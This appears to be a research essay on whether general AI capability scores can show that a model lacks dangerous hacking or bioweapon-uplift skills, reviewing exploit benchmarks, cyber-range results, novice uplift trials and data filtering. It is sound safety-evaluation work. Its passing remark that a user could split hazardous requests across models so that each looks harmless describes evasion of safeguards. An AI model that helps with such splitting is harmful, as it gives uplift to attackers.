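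Even if one route to an attack requires P, other routes may not. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that blocking an essential step reduces the risk from one pathway, but that assessing overall risk requires examining the alternatives. Suppose experts have listed four routes to an attack and are 95% sure that each one requires P. If their errors are independent, the chance that all four require it is 0.95⁴, or about 81%, before allowing for routes that nobody has listed.

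### Why an average is poor evidence that one ability is missing

Even if we know that every route requires P, a general capability score is a bad way to show that a model lacks P.

Suppose a general score is the plain average of ten abilities, each measured on the ECI's scale, and an attack requires a score of 150 for long-term planning. One model has 160 for planning and 130 for everything else, so its general score is 133. A second model has 145 for all ten. A developer who tested only models with general scores above 140 would test only the second model, even though only the first can plan well enough for the attack.

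A model that scored 100% on one of 59 benchmarks and zero on the rest would average 1.7%, so even an extremely low average doesn't rule out a perfect result on one benchmark. Real models don't have such lopsided results, because scores on different benchmarks correlate. But a developer who uses that correlation to infer that P is missing is relying on the general factor again, which this argument was supposed to avoid. Microsoft's screening, which treats six general abilities as precursors, has this problem when a developer looks only at overall performance. The developer should look at the result of a good test of P, and run one if the index doesn't include it.

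Averages can mislead even within one hazard. Rodriguez and colleagues gave Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model, 50 hacking challenges, and it solved 11, or 22%. Its success rate was 40% on operational security, which includes avoiding detection, but only about 6% on exploiting vulnerabilities. The 22% average therefore understates what the model can do for an attacker who already has an exploit and wants help staying hidden.

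Developers have begun to test candidate precursors directly. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's descriptions of several such tests. In one, which uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics, a model estimates the probability that an experiment will support a hypothesis. Another tests whether a model can invent new methods in computational biology, and a third tests how much of a simulated laboratory workflow it can complete alone. These tests are much closer to the relevant abilities than a general score is. But OpenAI says only that scientific creativity "could be a gateway" to dangerous research, so a model that failed the invention test might still be able to help with a known weapon.

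Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 contains an argument much like the one from a missing precursor. A model reaches one of Anthropic's danger thresholds if it can substitute for the scarce human expertise that Anthropic considers the primary barrier to developing new chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 couldn't do this, because its original ideas were weak, its strategic judgement was poor, and it made mistakes that took expertise to notice.

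Mythos 5.1 is one of the most capable models in general, so a general score would not have suggested that it lacked this expertise. Checking for a necessary precursor can therefore rule out a dangerous capability in a model with a high general score, and can also reveal a risk in a model whose low score made it seem safe.

The evidence that Mythos 5.1 lacks the expertise is thin, though. The *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that Anthropic's conclusion may rest on fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed help with chemical weapons. Two of those three rated the model's help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, while the third gave it zero out of four. Strategic judgement is much harder to test than, say, the ability to write a working program.

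### People, tools and other models

A chatbot can't make a biological weapon alone, because that takes a laboratory and access to pathogens, but an attacker with a laboratory may need only advice. The argument as it stands ignores this possibility and implies that no chatbot could be dangerous in this way, however much it knew. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) makes the related point that information alone may not be enough for a low-skill attacker who can't get into a laboratory or obtain dangerous materials.

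When the worry is uplift, the second premise therefore has to cover everyone and everything involved in the attack:

1. Hazardous skill H requires ability or resource P.
2. Neither the model nor the people, tools and other models working with it can supply P.

Conclusion: together, they cannot do H.

It is much harder to show from a low score that a model lacks something every attack needs. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a model will perform differently on a bottleneck test with internet access than without it, and that tools released later may let a model pass a test it now fails.

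It also warns that developers usually assess models one at a time, although two models may make up for each other's weaknesses. Suppose an attack requires a good idea and competent execution. One model has a 90% chance of supplying the idea and a 10% chance of executing it, and for a second model these chances are reversed. If the two steps are independent, an attacker succeeds 9% of the time with either model alone, but 81% of the time when using the first for the idea and the second for the execution.

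This is a particular problem for arguments from general scores, because a capable user or a widely available general-purpose model can supply the reasoning and planning that a low-scoring model lacks. Someone with a small model trained on exploit code could ask a stronger model for help with planning, and might be able to phrase each request so that it looked harmless. The small model would then need to contribute only its specialist skill.

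A model can also be dangerous without supplying the scarcest ability. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 did not reach the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons but could, without safeguards, significantly help well-resourced attackers. Those attackers may already employ people with some of the expertise the model lacks. *Do AI Biorisk Thresholds Need Intermediate Warning Levels?* proposes adding warning levels below the final thresholds, based on how far a model has reduced particular bottlenecks.

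### Who uses the model

A novice may need a model to supply almost everything, so one missing ability can be enough to stop them. An expert may want only a fact from a neighbouring field or help with tedious work, and can make up for the model's poor judgement. Anthropic found that users who knew how to challenge Mythos 5.1 caught more of its errors, while others carried the errors into their plans.

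There are also many people between these extremes. Anthropic's partner Frontier Design Group ran a defensive exercise in which five teams had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops from an engineered pathogen. Each team paired a biologist with an expert in using language models. The biologist was a plant disease specialist on two teams and a general microbiologist on the other three. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure.

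Seven of the nine participants who gave a rating thought the task would have been impossible without the model. All five teams had the model, so the exercise can't show how much it contributed, and five is a very small sample. But the exercise suggests that a model that can't replace a leading specialist could still enable a competent generalist to do much of a specialist's work. An assessment that considered only novices, or only whether the model could match the best experts, would miss this.

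One missing ability should be more reassuring if the model acts alone, unless it can get help from tools or other models. But it is harder to know which abilities a model acting alone would need. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that evaluators who understand a threat as well as the attackers do might be able to justify treating a proxy task as necessary for human misuse. They see no clear way to justify this for autonomous AI, which might find a route that no person would use and that doesn't require skill at the proxy task.

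The history of human attacks is therefore more useful the easier the missing ability is to replace. A model that could try thousands of targets at once might not need the months of careful reconnaissance that people needed for the same attack. But some requirements apply to any strategy. For example, a model that can't take actions through a computer can't break into a network on its own.

### When the argument is stronger than the one from a common cause

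The absence of a precursor can be good evidence that a model lacks a dangerous skill, even if the precursor fails as an early warning. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* points out that a precursor and a dangerous skill might appear at the same time if a third factor caused both. Developers waiting for the precursor would then get no warning. But if the dangerous skill requires the precursor, a finished model that lacks the precursor also lacks the skill.

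If the third factor is the only connection, though, the "precursor" isn't necessary. Its absence is then only correlated with the absence of the dangerous skill, and training on that skill alone could break the correlation. The argument from a missing precursor is stronger than the one from a common cause only if the attack can't work without the precursor.

This inference is strongest when a model acts alone on a task that can be done in only a few ways, all of which require an ability that evaluators can test directly. If the model does badly on that test despite serious elicitation, and can't get the ability from a tool or another model, the result is better evidence that it can't do the task than any general score. This holds even if the developer has trained the model heavily on exploit code, because the direct test would show whether that training had also supplied the ability.

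The case is weakest when a capable person wants advice, several routes are open and the supposed precursor is only something that past attackers found expensive. The general score might then be better evidence than the precursor score, if it has correctly predicted how much similar models help similar users. When experts can't agree on what an attack requires, the Frontier Model Forum describes simulating much of the attack from beginning to end. This takes far more resources, but evaluators can measure whether the model helps people succeed without first deciding which ability is indispensable.

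## Do hacking skills follow general scores?

We can check the inference from general scores best for hacking, because an evaluator can run an attack on an isolated computer and score it automatically, whereas a full test of help with a biological weapon needs people and a laboratory. Among leading models, those with higher general scores have mostly been better hackers, but the scores poorly predict how much better. Evaluators also concentrate their hardest tests on leading models, while an inability argument is about weak ones.

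### How Epoch builds the Cyber ECI

To build the Cyber ECI, Epoch AI first adds the 34 extra hacking benchmarks to the general data and fits everything together, which gives each added benchmark a difficulty and a slope. It then holds those numbers fixed and re-estimates each model's capability from its hacking results alone. Finally, it rescales the results to the general index's two anchors, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A model with a general score of 150 and a Cyber ECI of 160 hacks about as well as one would expect of a model with a general score of 160.

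The second step makes the comparison reasonably fair because a model's mathematics results no longer directly affect its hacking score. A model that is unusually good at hacking can therefore score far higher on the Cyber ECI than on the general index.

The joint fit is less fair because it assumes that a single capability explains both kinds of result. If most of the models tested on a new hacking benchmark are better at hacking than at other things, the fit will underestimate the benchmark's difficulty, and the Cyber ECI will understate those models' advantage in hacking.

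Rescaling can also create a difference where none exists. Suppose Claude 3.5 Sonnet hacks as well as a typical model with a general score of 130, but GPT-5 hacks only as well as one with a score of 145, five points below its own general score. Epoch's method stretches this 15-point gap to 20. A third model, whose hacking matches its general score of 160, then gets a Cyber ECI of 130 + 30 × 20/15 = 170 and looks like a hacking specialist. Epoch AI also warns that the scaling makes every domain rise at the same overall pace, so the Cyber ECI can be used to spot a sudden jump by one model, but not to tell whether hacking is improving faster than other domains.

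A stricter test would leave all hacking results out of the general score, estimate each hacking benchmark's difficulty and slope only from earlier models, and predict new models' hacking results before anyone had seen those results. Epoch already shows general scores beside the Cyber ECI, so much of the data exists.

### Mythos Preview was ahead in general too

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave it only to selected organisations, largely because of its hacking ability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks to see how unusual the model was. Mythos was about 7 months ahead of the trend in hacking since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months).

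These figures compare each model with its release date, not with its general score. A model that is better at everything than expected for its release date will also be better than expected at hacking, and that could have been predicted from its general score. Epoch AI does not report how well general scores would have predicted the hacking results.

Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, offers a rough check. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview reports that general capability rose 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast in the latest period as before, depending on where the company placed the break in the trend. A comment on *Over eight months of progress in two*, an essay about the model, quotes later Anthropic figures in which Mythos Preview is 5.8 points above a trend of 13.6 points a year. That is a lead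 of about 5 months (5.8 / 13.6 = 0.43 years).

Mythos Preview was therefore about 5 months ahead of trend in general capability and 7 months ahead in hacking. The two-month difference is well within the uncertainty of the hacking figure alone. The two trends aren't strictly comparable, since Anthropic's covers only its own best models, and Anthropic notes that few benchmarks were hard enough to measure Mythos Preview precisely. But most of the model's lead in hacking could reflect its lead in general capability.

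### Finding flaws and exploiting them

An attacker has to find a weakness in software and then write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the weakness. The evidence for a leap is much stronger for writing exploits than for finding weaknesses.

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results on two new benchmarks. ExploitBench gives models 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. All the models could trigger the flaws. Mythos Preview went on to run code of its own choosing in 21 cases, and no other model did this even once with the same tools. On ExploitGym, which has 898 known flaws in V8, the Linux kernel and other programs, Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw 157 times in runs of up to two hours. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous leading model, did so 15 times.

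Near the bottom of Epoch's curve, a modest gain in capability can multiply the success rate, so a general score might have predicted even a tenfold increase. Each extra index point multiplies the odds of success by e^a, where a is the slope. Between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, the odds of success on ExploitGym rose about 12.5-fold, from 15/883 to 157/741.

The general score would have predicted a large improvement from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, but fewer than half of Mythos Preview's successes unless ExploitGym is unusually steep. Mythos Preview appeared about two months after Opus 4.6, and Anthropic's trend adds about 2.3 points in that time. With the 5.8 points above trend, the gap between the two models is about 8 points. If these points are about the same size as Epoch's, the formula predicts 49 successes for Mythos Preview if ExploitGym has a slope of 0.15, and 77 if it has ARC-AGI's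 slope of 0.21. Mythos Preview actually had 157 successes, which would require a slope of about 0.31.

A weaker model's results can also understate what it can do. Anthropic tested whether models could turn crashes in the Firefox browser into working exploits. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better when evaluators removed the two most promising flaws. Anthropic hypothesises that the model recognised these two as the best candidates, failed to exploit them, and neglected others that it could have exploited.

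The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. Serious vulnerabilities disclosed by 21 organisations were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May, according to Epoch AI. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits to the search, so earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. In curl, heavily audited software that its maintainers had already scanned with several AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage may lie more in judging which flaws are real and serious.

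AISLE, a security start-up, claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the vulnerabilities that Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. If that's true, it matters more to the inability argument than Mythos Preview's own results do. Recognising a flaw in a short piece of code is easier than finding it in a large program, but an attacker could have a cheap model check the program piece by piece. A low general score might then be decent evidence that a model can't write a sophisticated exploit, but poor evidence that it can't help find vulnerabilities.

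### Attacks on simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, runs longer exercises on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a person about 20 hours to complete. A second range, "Cooling Tower", simulates an industrial control system.

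AISI tested an early version of Mythos Preview, then the stronger version that Anthropic gave to its partners. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* and *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* report the second round of tests. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* added a harder range, which has stronger security and no planted way in. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) gives the run counts for that range.

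| Range | Model | Completed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | none |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, early version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, early version | none |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
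| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Where we can compare general scores, the model with the higher score did better on these ranges. Mythos Preview scored higher than Opus 4.6 on Anthropic's index. GPT-6 Astra ranked first on the ECI, so the older GPT-5.6 Sol must have ranked below it. General scores would have been a good guide to which models to test first on these ranges.

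Predicting what the models would achieve is much harder. On average, Opus 4.6 completed 16 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, and the early Mythos Preview completed 22. That moderate improvement was enough to raise completed attacks from none to three in ten.

Two OpenAI models show the same pattern more clearly. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that builds security tests, compares GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on CyScenarioBench, a set of long attacks. The success rate rose from 27% for Sol to 59% for Astra. By Epoch's formula, with a slope of 0.15, that rise corresponds to a gain of about 9 index points. On Zero Energy, the success rate rose from zero to 100% between the same two models. Long attacks magnify small gains in reliability, so an error of a few points in the general score could lead a forecaster to predict failure when the model would succeed.

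Descriptions of a test may not help much with the forecast either. Irregular also used FrontierCyber, in which models attack real software and hardware in challenges sorted by difficulty. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the easy challenges, 15% of the medium ones and 17% of the hard ones. GPT-6 Astra solved a larger share of the hard challenges (39%) than of the medium ones (30%). The test's designers are experts, but their difficulty labels didn't match the models' success rates. Someone guessing the difficulty of a hazard test that no model had taken would probably do no better.

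The pace of improvement is some evidence that hacking skills follow general scores. AISI also measures a time horizon for hacking tasks. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in February 2026 that this horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. By Epoch's rule of thumb, METR's time horizon doubles with every five index points. At Anthropic's rate of 13.6 points a year, that takes 4.4 months, so hacking improved at roughly the pace one would predict from general scores. But almost any two abilities that developers are improving quickly would look related over time. AISI's estimates have also changed quickly. As recently as November 2025 it put the doubling time at 8 months, and after the February estimate newer models surpassed its projections again.

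The ranges are easier than many real targets. The early ones had no active defenders, and models weren't penalized for setting off alarms. Zero Energy had no defenders either, and a setup error gave the models extra starting access. On the other hand, AISI found that Mythos Preview was still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens (pieces of text that a model processes), so a larger budget would probably have raised its results, and a general score doesn't indicate how much an attacker will spend.

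A general score may also stop describing the model that people use if the developer continues training after calculating it. Epoch found that the early version of Mythos Preview was about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5, and that a later version with the same name was much better. The early version has a Cyber ECI but no general score.

### General ability or practice at hacking?

According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview on security tasks, and its hacking skills arose from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous behaviour. A realist would expect this. *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026) says instead that the leap in hacking probably came from explicit reinforcement learning, in which developers let a model practise tasks and reward it for success. If so, the leap is at least partly a residual that the general score does not capture.

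The jump in Anthropic's general index fits the company's account, as does Claude Opus 4.7, which was only 1.0 point above the general trend. Cheng and colleagues found that only Mythos Preview exploited all 12 contracts in a set of flawed smart contracts (programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency). Its simulated takings were $35 million, about 75% more than the next best model's.

GPT-5.5's results also suggest that Anthropic had not found a special method for teaching hacking. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports AISI's view that recent gains are not limited to one family of models. However, several developers could have started training their models on security tasks at about the same time, which weakens this evidence.

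Mythos Preview's uneven improvement is some evidence for special practice. It improved far more at writing exploits than a typical slope would predict, while the evidence that it got better at finding flaws is weak. But a test on which scores rise steeply with general capability could produce the same pattern without special practice. Anthropic knows what it trained the model on, but outsiders can't settle the question from benchmark scores. I think Anthropic's account explains most of the leap, since the general index rose so much at the same time, but it may leave a sizeable part of the gain in exploit writing unexplained.

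Even if the account is right, "general" improvements in coding and autonomy may raise a general score only slightly. If coding benchmarks had a quarter of the weight in an index, a model that gained 20 points on those alone would gain only about 5 overall. Claudiness was a sign of such uneven skills, since models good at autonomous work were often weaker at other skills in the index. A score based on software engineering alone might therefore predict hacking better than the full index does.

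Neither explanation suggests that a developer would have skipped hacking tests on Mythos Preview because of its general score. Triage worked as it should, because Anthropic saw early in training that the model would probably have very strong general capabilities and so arranged a 24-hour review of its behaviour before allowing widespread use inside the company.

The explanations have different consequences for weaker models, as do Epoch's deep and contingent worlds. If practice at hacking was enough, somebody could give the same practice to a model with a much lower general score. We can't infer from Mythos Preview how well that would work, because it was also among the most capable models at everything else.

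### Capable models that hack badly

If hacking skill closely follows general ability, few models with high general scores should be bad at hacking. Meta's Muse Spark may be one such model. Tech Jack Solutions reports a general score of 154 for Muse Spark, four points above GPT-5's, yet Epoch AI lists its result on CyScenarioBench as zero. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also scored zero, while Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16.6% and Mythos Preview 29.2%.

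Whether Muse Spark's zero is surprising depends on the benchmark's slope. GPT-6 Astra scored 59% with a general score of 166. If the slope is 0.15, the formula predicts 19% for a model at 154. The chance of failing all ten independent attempts would then be about 12%, so a zero would be mildly surprising. If the slope is 0.3, the prediction is only 4%, and the chance of ten failures is about 68%. Muse Spark may be much worse at hacking than its general score suggests, or the test may be too hard to measure a model at that level. Refusals or poor elicitation could also have lowered its result.

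A model like this doesn't directly weaken the inability argument, because a general score that overstates a model's hacking skill leads at worst to an unnecessary test. But if a model's hacking skill can fall that far below what its general score suggests, it is harder to assume that no model's skill is as far above.

A capable model trained without material on offensive hacking would better test the link. Beam, a large open-weight model from Reflection, comes close. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that Reflection curated its training data to exclude collections of exploits, malware source code and accounts of how attackers operate. But the filtering may have been limited. The report's section on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, mentions removing duplicates, personal data and sexual content, and leaves filters for specific harms to future work.

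Reflection tested Beam on 50 unpublished challenges from Irregular, in which a model has to break into a system to retrieve hidden text. Beam solved 9 of the 14 easy challenges and about half of the 21 medium ones. It solved the second-most hard challenges of any model in the comparison, but it failed the single expert challenge and left the long attacks from CyScenarioBench mostly unsolved. Overall, it beat every Western open model but not the leading Chinese ones. Reflection's testing software wasn't tuned for security work, so better elicitation might have raised these results.

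If the filtering was thorough, Beam is good evidence for the realist. Its developers gave it extensive practice at software engineering and using the command line, and those skills seem to have carried over to hacking. If some hacking examples remained in the data, Beam may have learned from them, and its results are weaker evidence about general ability. In either case, a developer who tried to keep exploits out of the training data can't assume that a strong coding model is a weak hacker.

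## Does biological uplift follow general scores?

Making a biological weapon takes a person working in a laboratory, so a general score predicts uplift only if three things are true. The score has to predict what a model knows about dangerous biology, that knowledge has to make the model good at solving laboratory problems, and the model's advice has to let a person do more in the laboratory. Among ordinary models, general scores strongly predict knowledge of dangerous biology. The largest trial so far did not detect an effect of model advice on what people could do in the laboratory.

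### What models know about dangerous biology

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) compared models' general scores with their results on WMDP, the multiple-choice test of knowledge that might help with an attack. It covered 24 base models and 22 chat models, which have had further training to follow instructions. The general score was the first principal component of the models' scores on 14 benchmarks. Models' ranks on the biology part of WMDP correlated with their general ranks at 0.91 for base models and 0.87 for chat models. (The paper prints these figures with a minus sign because it counts more hazardous knowledge as less safety.) For the chemistry and hacking parts, the correlations were between 0.86 and 0.88.

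A correlation of 0.87 would make a low general score quite reassuring. If results follow a bell curve, a model whose general score is two standard deviations below average has about a 0.02% chance of above-average hazardous knowledge.

The figures are from 2024, and they probably overstate how well the general score tracks dangerous biological knowledge. The score's 14 benchmarks included a medical exam and MMLU, which has a section on virology, so it already covered some of the same subject matter. Skill at taking tests also raises WMDP scores. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% on the biology part, compared with 25% for random guessing. A model that is generally good at spotting the likely answer could do well without knowing much about pathogens.

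Ren and colleagues also tested whether models would give harmful answers to biological and chemical requests. Among base models, those with higher general scores did so more often, with a correlation of 0.54. Among chat models the correlation was only 0.04, presumably because developers had trained them to refuse. Treating this second test as a measure of ability would lead to the wrong conclusion that dangerous knowledge is unrelated to general capability.

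### Solving laboratory problems

The Virology Capabilities Test has practical questions about working out why an experiment failed, which is different from knowing facts about viruses. For each question, a model has to pick out every correct statement from a list. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that the leading model in the original study got 43.8% right, while virologists got 22.1% on questions within their own specialties. According to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on such questions in early 2025.

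These results compare models with people, so they don't show how closely troubleshooting ability follows general scores from one model to the next. But they do show that a model whose general score is low by today's standards could still beat most virologists on this test. Even GPT-5, which came out after o3, is now far behind the leaders on the ECI, so a new model as capable as o3 would look weak today.

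Models do less well when they must decide what to do without a list of options. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) contains 20 tasks built from the records of real laboratories working on drug discovery and genomics. It is unrelated to the older LAB-Bench. An agent receives everything the laboratory knew at some point and must choose the next step. Graders then compare that choice with the laboratory's actual decision on 20 to 22 criteria. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%, while the other three agents scored between 18% and 30%. GPT-6 Astra had also led the ECI, but five agents are too few to estimate a correlation.

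The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but seldom chose the right next one. A one-sentence hint was often enough to show that they had the necessary knowledge. A biologist could supply that hint, but a novice might not, so this is another case in which a capable user makes up for what the model lacks.

### Novices with a model's help

Two recent trials measured how much models help people with little or no experience of laboratory biology. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on computer-based problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) gave 153 novices access to a laboratory for eight weeks. Both trials compared novices who had leading models and the internet with novices who had only the internet.

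| Trial | Task | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, average score | Virology Capabilities Test | 27.7% | 5.1% |
| | Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 10.4% |
| | DNA fragment design, by computer | 77.8% | 16.7% |
| | Long virology design problem | 53.4% | 58.2% |
| Hong and colleagues, share who succeeded | Growing cells in the laboratory | 68.8% | 55.3% |
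| | Core laboratory sequence | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Across all the computer-based tasks, access to the models multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 4.16 (95% interval: 2.63 to 6.87), raising accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. On three of the four tests for which Zhang and colleagues had expert results, novices with models beat experts who had only the internet. The long virology problem was the exception to the general pattern, perhaps because everyone received the key scientific paper, which left the models less to contribute.

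However, users did not always get the full benefit of the models' ability. On a test of molecular biology, novices with models scored 25.3%, below both the experts (32.5%) and the best model working alone (49.2%). About half the participants with access to models expressed uncertainty when different models gave different answers, and they couldn't always tell which one to trust. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, participants with models outscored the best model alone, though some had found those questions posted online.

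Hong and colleagues found no significant difference in laboratory success between people with and without models. Participants used harmless materials in five tasks that modelled the steps for producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main outcome was completing the three core tasks, which 4 of 77 people with models did, compared with 5 of 76 without. The ratio of the success rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the chance of success by three-quarters or raised it from 6.6% to about 17%.

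The trial was large, but so few people finished that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. Other measures favoured the models. People who had them grew cells successfully about six days sooner, and at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more of them got that far. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models raise the success rate on a typical task 1.42-fold (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62).

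Two earlier laboratory trials were much smaller. According to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), an Anthropic trial with eight people found no evidence of uplift, and a pilot with ten found a trend in favour of the group with AI.

Models with high scores therefore did provide uplift on written and computer-based problems, but their effect on laboratory work was small or absent, at least for the models of mid-2025. Experts and skilled forecasters who knew how strong those models were had expected a larger effect. Before the results came out, they predicted that 27% of the group with models would complete the core tasks, compared with 12% of the group without them. They had more information than a general score provides, yet they overestimated both how easy the work was and how much the models would help.

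### Does more capability bring more uplift?

Testing whether uplift follows general scores requires giving similar people models of different strengths. Anthropic came close when it measured how much two Claude 4 models helped people write plans for acquiring a biological weapon. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* lists a 2.53-fold improvement with Opus 4 and a 1.70-fold improvement with Sonnet 4, the weaker model. This order matches the models' general capability, but a comparison of two models without confidence intervals is only weak evidence that uplift follows general scores.

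Reflection also compared Beam and its rival Kimi K3 by having novices plan how to reconstruct a virus. The *Beam Model Technical Report* concludes that neither offers material uplift. That conclusion is too strong, because the trial could easily have missed an effect. It had very few participants, one of whom was a large outlier, and involved no laboratory work.

General scores can be weakly related to uplift even if each step between them is fairly strong. Suppose general scores correlate with hazardous knowledge at 0.87, as they did for Ren and colleagues' chat models. Suppose knowledge then correlates with troubleshooting at 0.8, and troubleshooting with uplift at 0.5 (I made up these two figures). If general scores are related to uplift only through knowledge and then troubleshooting, they correlate with uplift at 0.87 × 0.8 × 0.5, or about 0.35. A model two standard deviations below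 average in general scores would then have about a 23% chance of giving above-average uplift, compared with a 0.02% chance of having above-average hazardous knowledge.

Safety may be easier to infer for weak models. A model that knows no virology can hardly give good advice about it, so a lack of knowledge could rule out uplift even though plenty of knowledge doesn't guarantee it. But in that case the evidence for safety is the missing knowledge, which a developer can test for directly and with little effort.

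### Bad advice or unskilled hands?

Models that outperform virologists on a test may have helped novices so little in the lab because of tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people acquire by doing laboratory work and can't easily get from text. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which fits this explanation. But more than half the participants without models learned to grow cells, a task the researchers had expected to be hard because it requires tacit knowledge. That result gives some support to Jia, Bostock and Mak's argument that inexperience is a weak barrier.

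Another explanation is that the models gave bad advice. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans), researchers from SecureBio and RAND reviewed the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. They looked at one task in which people had to work out which pieces of DNA to combine before doing any work by hand. This planning needs only a computer, so a good model should have been able to do it.

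The original analysis counted 56 people with access to models as having requested the right materials, of whom only 12 completed the task. This 21% success rate made hands-on skill look like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong pieces and used them. Rodriguez and colleagues counted only 29 people who used the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt. If 12 of those 29 succeeded, the success rate for the hands-on part was 41%. That rate may be too high for everyone else, since the people who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench.

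Rodriguez and colleagues add that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes they found, and that the older models were much worse at handling badly written questions. If bad advice was a large part of the problem, better models should produce more uplift, and the relation between general scores and uplift may now be stronger than it was in 2025. A robot can also sometimes carry out a model's instructions in place of a novice. In laboratory tests that Chan and colleagues describe, a robot correctly assembled DNA using instructions written by OpenAI's o4-mini.

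The trial is more useful for an inability argument, which has to extrapolate down to weaker models instead. Participants had models such as o3, Claude Opus 4 and, for the last two weeks, GPT-5, with the developers' safety classifiers off. An ordinary chat model with a lower general score than these would probably give novices no more help with lab work, so its developer could reasonably cite the trial as supporting evidence. But the estimate only covers novices doing these particular tasks. Chan and colleagues think people with a basic university training in biology may gain more, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers.

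It is also unclear how much uplift in the lab would matter. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a hypothetical repeat of the trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

### Taking the knowledge out

The high correlation between general scores and hazardous knowledge comes from models that learned from much the same internet text. O'Brien and colleagues varied the text. They trained several models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned). They trained one model on unfiltered text and others on text from which they had removed documents that might teach something relevant to biological threats. Their stricter filter removed every document containing at least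 two terms from a list, which came to between 8% and 9% of documents.

Filtering caused no noticeable loss on general benchmarks, which covered common sense, reading and the 53 MMLU subjects furthest from the filtered material. But it greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the hazard. The filtered models scored no better than chance on a version of WMDP in which a model can't compare the possible answers, and they scored worse than the unfiltered model on multiple-choice questions. A general score that excluded biology would have been about the same for all these models, as it was for the hypothetical Ash and Birch.

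O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models further on 305 million tokens of scientific text related to biological threats, which took about 17 hours on two processors. The models were still substantially resistant after 10,000 steps. Further training on unrelated encyclopedia articles did not raise their hazardous knowledge.

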